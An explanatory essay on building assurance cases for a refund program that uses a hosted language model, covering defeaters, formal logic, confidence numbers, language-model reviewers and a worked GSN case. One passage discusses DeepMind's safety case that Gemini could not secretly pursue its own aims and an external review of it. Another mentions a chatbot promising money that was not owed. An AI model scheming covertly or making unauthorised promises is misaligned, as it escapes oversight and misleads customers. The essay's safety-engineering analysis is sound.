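A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bank statement showing 1,400 dollars of refunds last Tuesday. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. If somebody changed the server after the configuration review, G2.2 may still be true, but the review no longer supports it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining assurance cases, requires the team to refute each defeater, reduce the problem or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. If the team does none of these for a significant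 doubt, the case has failed.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case that had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage of the official Nimrod Review (2009) quoted in London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

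The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record gave some indication of how often the fleet crashed, but their task was to find dangers that had not yet caused a crash. They assumed the aircraft was safe when they were supposed to show it, and the work became a paperwork exercise. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults of military safety cases at the time, including obscure language, too little input from operators and audits that looked only at the process.

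A shop can repeat this mistake on a small scale. If its refund program has run for a year without complaints, the staff may write the assurance case to confirm what they already believe.

### Does formal logic strengthen the argument?

Several researchers have proposed translating assurance arguments into logic so that software can check the reasoning. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) surveyed 20 papers that propose this. Few claimed a specific benefit, and none had substantial evidence for one.

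"Formal" can mean that rules determine which boxes in the argument's diagram may connect, that symbols replace words, or that the argument is deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. Most safety arguments contain a step that is not deductive. For example, a team looks carefully for hazards, deals with every one it finds, and concludes that it has dealt with all hazards. Adding the premise "we have found all hazards" makes this step deductive, but that premise is just as doubtful as the original conclusion.

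Graydon shows what a logic checker can miss with three statements in the logic programming language Prolog. Two are facts: the fictional Desert Bank is a bank, and a bank is next to a river. The third is a rule that if a kind of thing is next to something, each thing of that kind is too. From these, Prolog proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings, but Prolog misses this because it only processes the symbols.

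Real arguments seem to fail mostly in ways like this. Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies of seven kinds in three industrial safety arguments. The most common was using the wrong reasons for a claim (16 cases), followed by ambiguous language (10). None of the seven kinds is strictly a fault of logical form. The Nimrod team's reasoning was circular, which a proof checker can detect only if the conclusion appears among the written premises. No checker would have detected the team's assumption that the aircraft was safe, because it was an attitude rather than a written premise.

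Formal logic also excludes many managers, operators and mechanical engineers, who can't read it but need to understand why a system is safe before they change it. Graydon points out that if the resulting misunderstandings cause more errors than the checker finds, formalisation makes the system less safe. Experiments could test this, for example by timing readers of formal and informal versions of an argument and checking what they understood.

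John Rushby, one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, proposed leaving the mechanical parts to software so that experts have more time for the rest. A reviewer could also remove an assumption and see which parts of the proof fail. This is probably the most useful feature for a pipeline with a hosted model, because the assumption that the model is unchanged will eventually fail. But a plain list of which claims depend on which assumptions would show much the same thing.

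*Assurance 2.0* (2020) offers a compromise in which arguments are mostly deductive but written in ordinary language, using a small set of standard steps. Each step can have a side claim, such as "the list of hazards is complete", which states when the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Reviewers then search for defeaters. This approach doesn't supply the evidence Graydon demands, but it keeps the argument readable and states the doubtful premise openly.

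### Numbers for confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found that nine of them gave implausible results in some examples.

In one example, a system has 21 hazards, and the technique rates the support for the safety claim at 0.801 out of 1. When the formal verification for one hazard goes badly wrong, the rating of that evidence falls from 0.8 to 0.05, but the overall rating falls only to 0.765. The technique still accepts the argument, whereas an engineer would stop and find out what had happened.

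The calculated confidence can also depend on how the writer divides the claims. A technique that averages two claims with 95 and 50 percent confidence gives 72.5 percent. If the writer splits the stronger claim into ten parts and gives each 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent, although the evidence is the same.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have dealt with the defeaters and judged every claim true and every step sound. The hazard with the failed verification would not pass this review, so the team would have to repair the case before anyone calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the splitting example contrived, because each of ten small pieces of evidence deserves less confidence than the whole.

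Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the confidence in the side claim. In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 85 to 0.01 percent, but the confidence in safety calculated with one technique fell only from 89.5 to 86.4 percent. With 90 percent confidence in the other claims, Bloomfield and Rushby's method gives 0.9 · 0.85 = 76.5 percent before the drop and 0.009 percent after it.

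An earlier method for calculating confidence in an assurance case multiplied the confidence in all the smaller claims, so 20 claims at 95 percent each gave only 36 percent overall. Its developers no longer recommend it for general use. Their new calculation depends on why there are several claims, for instance whether they cover different situations or support the same conclusion in different ways.

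This reply deals with the counterexamples, but only by leaving the hardest decisions to the reviewers' judgement. Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples and the hope that the method will prove valuable. Until someone tests the method on real decisions, calculated confidence is better suited to finding weak spots in a case than to approving it.

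One of their formulas is useful even with rough guesses. Let P be the probability that the argument is right, R_ok the risk if it is right and R_bad the risk if it is not:

```
R  =  P · R_ok  +  (1 − P) · R_bad
```

Suppose the owner is 90 percent confident in the argument that at most 2 percent of decisions are wrong, and thinks 30 percent might be wrong if the argument fails. The overall risk is then 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 30 = 4.8 percent, and most of it comes from doubt about the argument. Testing more emails would do little to reduce the risk if the doubt is about whether the reviewers apply the refund policy correctly.

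### Language models as reviewers of cases

Reviewing a case takes a long time. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. They had four language models review four published cases, using criteria from the GSN standard such as whether the argument is well formed and whether it withstands criticism. Some prompts contained what they call predicate-based rules, which prescribe records such as

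```
Issue(G3, "Overinfusion" is mitigated)
Suggest(I1, G3, Add concrete evidence such as infusion pump test results ...)
```

The example is about a pump that gives patients painkillers. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly noticed that nobody had supported the claim about overinfusion.

One of the researchers scored all 960 reviews from the experiment for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 2.92 with a plain request, 2.02 with the rules and 1.95 with the rules and a worked example. The prompts with rules also explained each step of the review in English, so the symbols may have contributed nothing. The notation is an interface description, because it prescribes how to report a problem without defining when there is one.

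The four models also gave each case a mark, and their marks agreed about as often as chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). All four missed some unsupported claims and reported some problems that did not exist. For example, the pump's case used the label G3 for two claims, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support when only one did. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to correct the reviews.

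If a model helps write or review the case for a model call, the resulting text may persuade readers who don't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing whether the decision-maker understands the case. The decision-maker might have to defend it without automated help, or find the flaw in a plausible but wrong argument. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but had not yet tried them on anyone.

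### What existing methods need to know about a component

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is the best-known guidance on safety cases for machine learning components. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a GSN pattern that the team fills in. The process suits components such as pedestrian detectors, because engineers can state the distance at which a detector must recognise a person and how often it may fail.

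AMLAS becomes hard to apply to a general-purpose model call at the second stage, where the shop would need a safety requirement for the call. "Refund customers who deserve it" isn't a safety requirement until somebody defines "deserve". The data and training stages require the team to examine both, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. The shop could still follow the verification and deployment stages if it had a requirement to verify.

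Safety standards for bought-in components rely on documents from the supplier. Barrett and colleagues describe these documents: a safety manual under the industrial standard IEC 61508, assumptions of use under the car standard ISO 26262, and application conditions under the railway standard EN 50129. Each works like a contract whose assumptions the buyer has to make true. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, also starts from safety requirements for the AI component. A model provider may guarantee that outputs follow a schema, but it doesn't promise anything about refunds and could hardly do so without knowing the shop's policy.

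Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have also drafted safety cases about large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them.

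Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case neither defined "severe harm" nor made clear whether the assured system included tools and memory. To test the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth, the reviewers also looked for severe harm that required none. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars, but this falls short of the reviewers' own threshold of 1 billion dollars. The CrowdStrike outage is still enough to cast doubt on the premise.

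Feakins and colleagues have a broader objection to frontier safety cases. Most of these cases justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test, but they base their safety case on decisions they made throughout the design. A company that only buys access to a model can't make that kind of case for the model, although it can for its own code.

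Barrett and colleagues tried to use Google DeepMind's case from the position of an imagined customer, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The case was of little help because it assumed Google's own oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't get. The reviewers had also read "severe harm" as more than 1 billion dollars, while RobotCorp could tolerate at most 10 million. Barrett and colleagues ended up changing RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

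Even a perfect frontier safety case would not help the shop much, because a model that could never cause a catastrophe could still refund the wrong customers.

### Four ways to treat the call

Since no supplier will provide the missing specification, the shop has to build its case without one or write a narrower one itself.

An owner who **treats the call as untrusted** assumes that the model may return anything and argues only from the surrounding code, using proofs that hold for any reply. The case remains valid whenever the model changes, but it covers only limits. If refunds are capped at $1,000 a day, the worst case is $365,000 a year in refunds, but the case doesn't show that any single refund is right. A lower cap would reduce the worst-case loss but make more customers wait.

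**A model call should have a measured contract that expires after every relevant change.** A review of 149 fresh emails without an error would support the 2 percent limit at 95 percent confidence. The shop has to repeat this review, which takes the staff about two and a half hours, each time the contract expires. A model that errs on 1 percent of emails meets the limit but has only a 22 percent chance of passing this review, so the shop should plan a larger test that allows some errors.

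The model's task can be narrowed until it is clear what a correct answer is. For example, the model could only copy the order number from the email, while code applies the 30-day rule. Code can then check part of the model's answer against the order records. This design is less flexible, because a customer whose lamp arrived a week late gets a rejection on day 31, and emails without an order number go to the staff. Somebody also has to justify the 30-day rule.

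An assurance case can exclude the model call from the safety argument if the model only suggests a decision and a member of staff makes it. The argument then relies on the staff, whose time is the main cost. But if they approve whatever the model suggests, the payments still depend on the model. The shop could test for this by inserting suggestions it knows to be wrong and counting how many the staff reject.

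These treatments suit different claims, so one case can combine them.

### A case for the refund program

Suppose the model returns an action and an amount, and ordinary code does everything else. The top of the case could look like this:

```
G1    (goal)           The refund program is acceptable for use without
                       staff approval
  C1    (context)        program version 14, prompt version 6, one dated model
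  C2    (context)        "wrong" means contrary to the shop's written rules
  S1    (strategy)       argue over each harm the owner wants to limit
  J1    (justification)  why these are the harms that matter
    G2    (goal)           No day's refunds exceed 1,000 dollars
    G3    (goal)           Each refund goes to the customer who asked for it
    G4    (goal)           At most 2 percent of decisions are wrong
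```

G2 needs a third supporting claim, G2.3, that every amount reaching the monitor is a whole number of at least zero. Otherwise, an amount of −500 could lower the monitor's running total without returning any money, and the program could then pay out 500 dollars too much.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2: daily limit | model-independent guarantee | proof of the rule, review of the server's configuration | after a network error, the program pays twice but the monitor counts once |
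| G2.3: form of the amount | interface description | the parser's code, tests with −50, 2.5 and "fifty" | the lower limit appears only in the prompt, so −50 passes |
| G3: right customer | model-independent guarantee | code review showing that the account comes from the order record | the email supplies the order number, so it also selects the account |
| G4: right decision | conditional guarantee | staff review of 149 fresh emails without an error | after Christmas, many people return presents that somebody else bought |

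The shop can remove three of these defeaters by changing the code. It can give each refund a unique number so that the payment service ignores repeats, put the limit in the type that the parser checks, and find the order through the customer's login instead of the email. The parser then enforces G2.3 for any reply, but the claim still covers only the form of the amount.

Changing the code cannot remove the defeater for G4, because G4 depends on future emails resembling the sample. The owner can only limit how long the claim lasts and take a new sample in January. G1 relies on G4, so it is also a conditional guarantee, even though two of its branches hold for any model.

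J1 should also have a defeater, since it serves as the hazard list. If the model also writes the letters to customers, it might promise money that the shop doesn't owe, as Air Canada's chatbot did. None of the three goals covers this hazard. The simplest solution is to use fixed letters, which takes the model out of this part of the argument.

### A schema result in the wrong place

Suppose somebody adds another piece of evidence under G4: "All of 10,000 replies passed the schema check." The diagram is still valid GSN, because a solution may support a goal. A checker for formal logic might accept it too:

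```
correct(reply)                               (passed the schema check)
correct(reply)  →  correct(decision)         (premise)
so correct(decision)
```

This argument equivocates in the same way as the Desert Bank example. "Correct" refers to the form of the reply in the first line and to the customer's refund in the last. The number 10,000 makes the problem worse because it looks like much stronger evidence than a review of 149 emails.

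Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that exposes the problem. For evidence E and a claim C, it is

```
log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]
```

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. When the decoder enforces the schema and every reply finishes, all 10,000 replies pass whether the decisions are right or wrong. The evidence has probability 1 in both cases, so the measure is log 1 = 0. Testing a million replies would give the same result.

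The staff review does distinguish more accurate models from less accurate ones. A model that is wrong on 1 percent of emails has a 22 percent chance of handling 149 without an error, compared with 0.05 percent for one that is wrong on 5 percent, so the result is about 470 times as likely with the better model. The schema result belongs under G2.3, which concerns only the form of the amount.

### Changes that reopen the case

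RobotCorp's draft case covers three months. If the provider updates the model in that time, the new version may not add code to the product until the company has tested it again. The shop can use the same arrangement, with staff approving refunds until the new test is complete. Only some claims need new evidence after each change:

| Change | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| The provider updates or replaces the model | G4 |
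| Somebody edits the prompt, even to correct a mistake | G4 |
| New sampling or reasoning settings | G4 |
| New output schema or parser | G2.3, G2, G4 |
| The model gets a new tool or source of data | G2, G3, G4, J1 |
| New payment code or a new route to the payment service | G2, G3 |
| New refund rules | G4, including the reference answers |
| New products, a new season or a wave of copied stories | G4 |

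G2 and G3 still hold after a change of model or prompt because their proofs cover every possible reply. They may not hold after a new tool is added. If the tool lets the model send commands to the server, for example, the model may be able to reach the payment service without passing through the monitor.

The provider may also change something without announcing it. The shop can check for this by running the reviewed emails through the program every week, which takes little work because the staff have already decided the right answers. The owner should decide in advance how many new errors will suspend automatic payments, because by the time errors appear, the staff will be used to the program and may be inclined to think it is safe.
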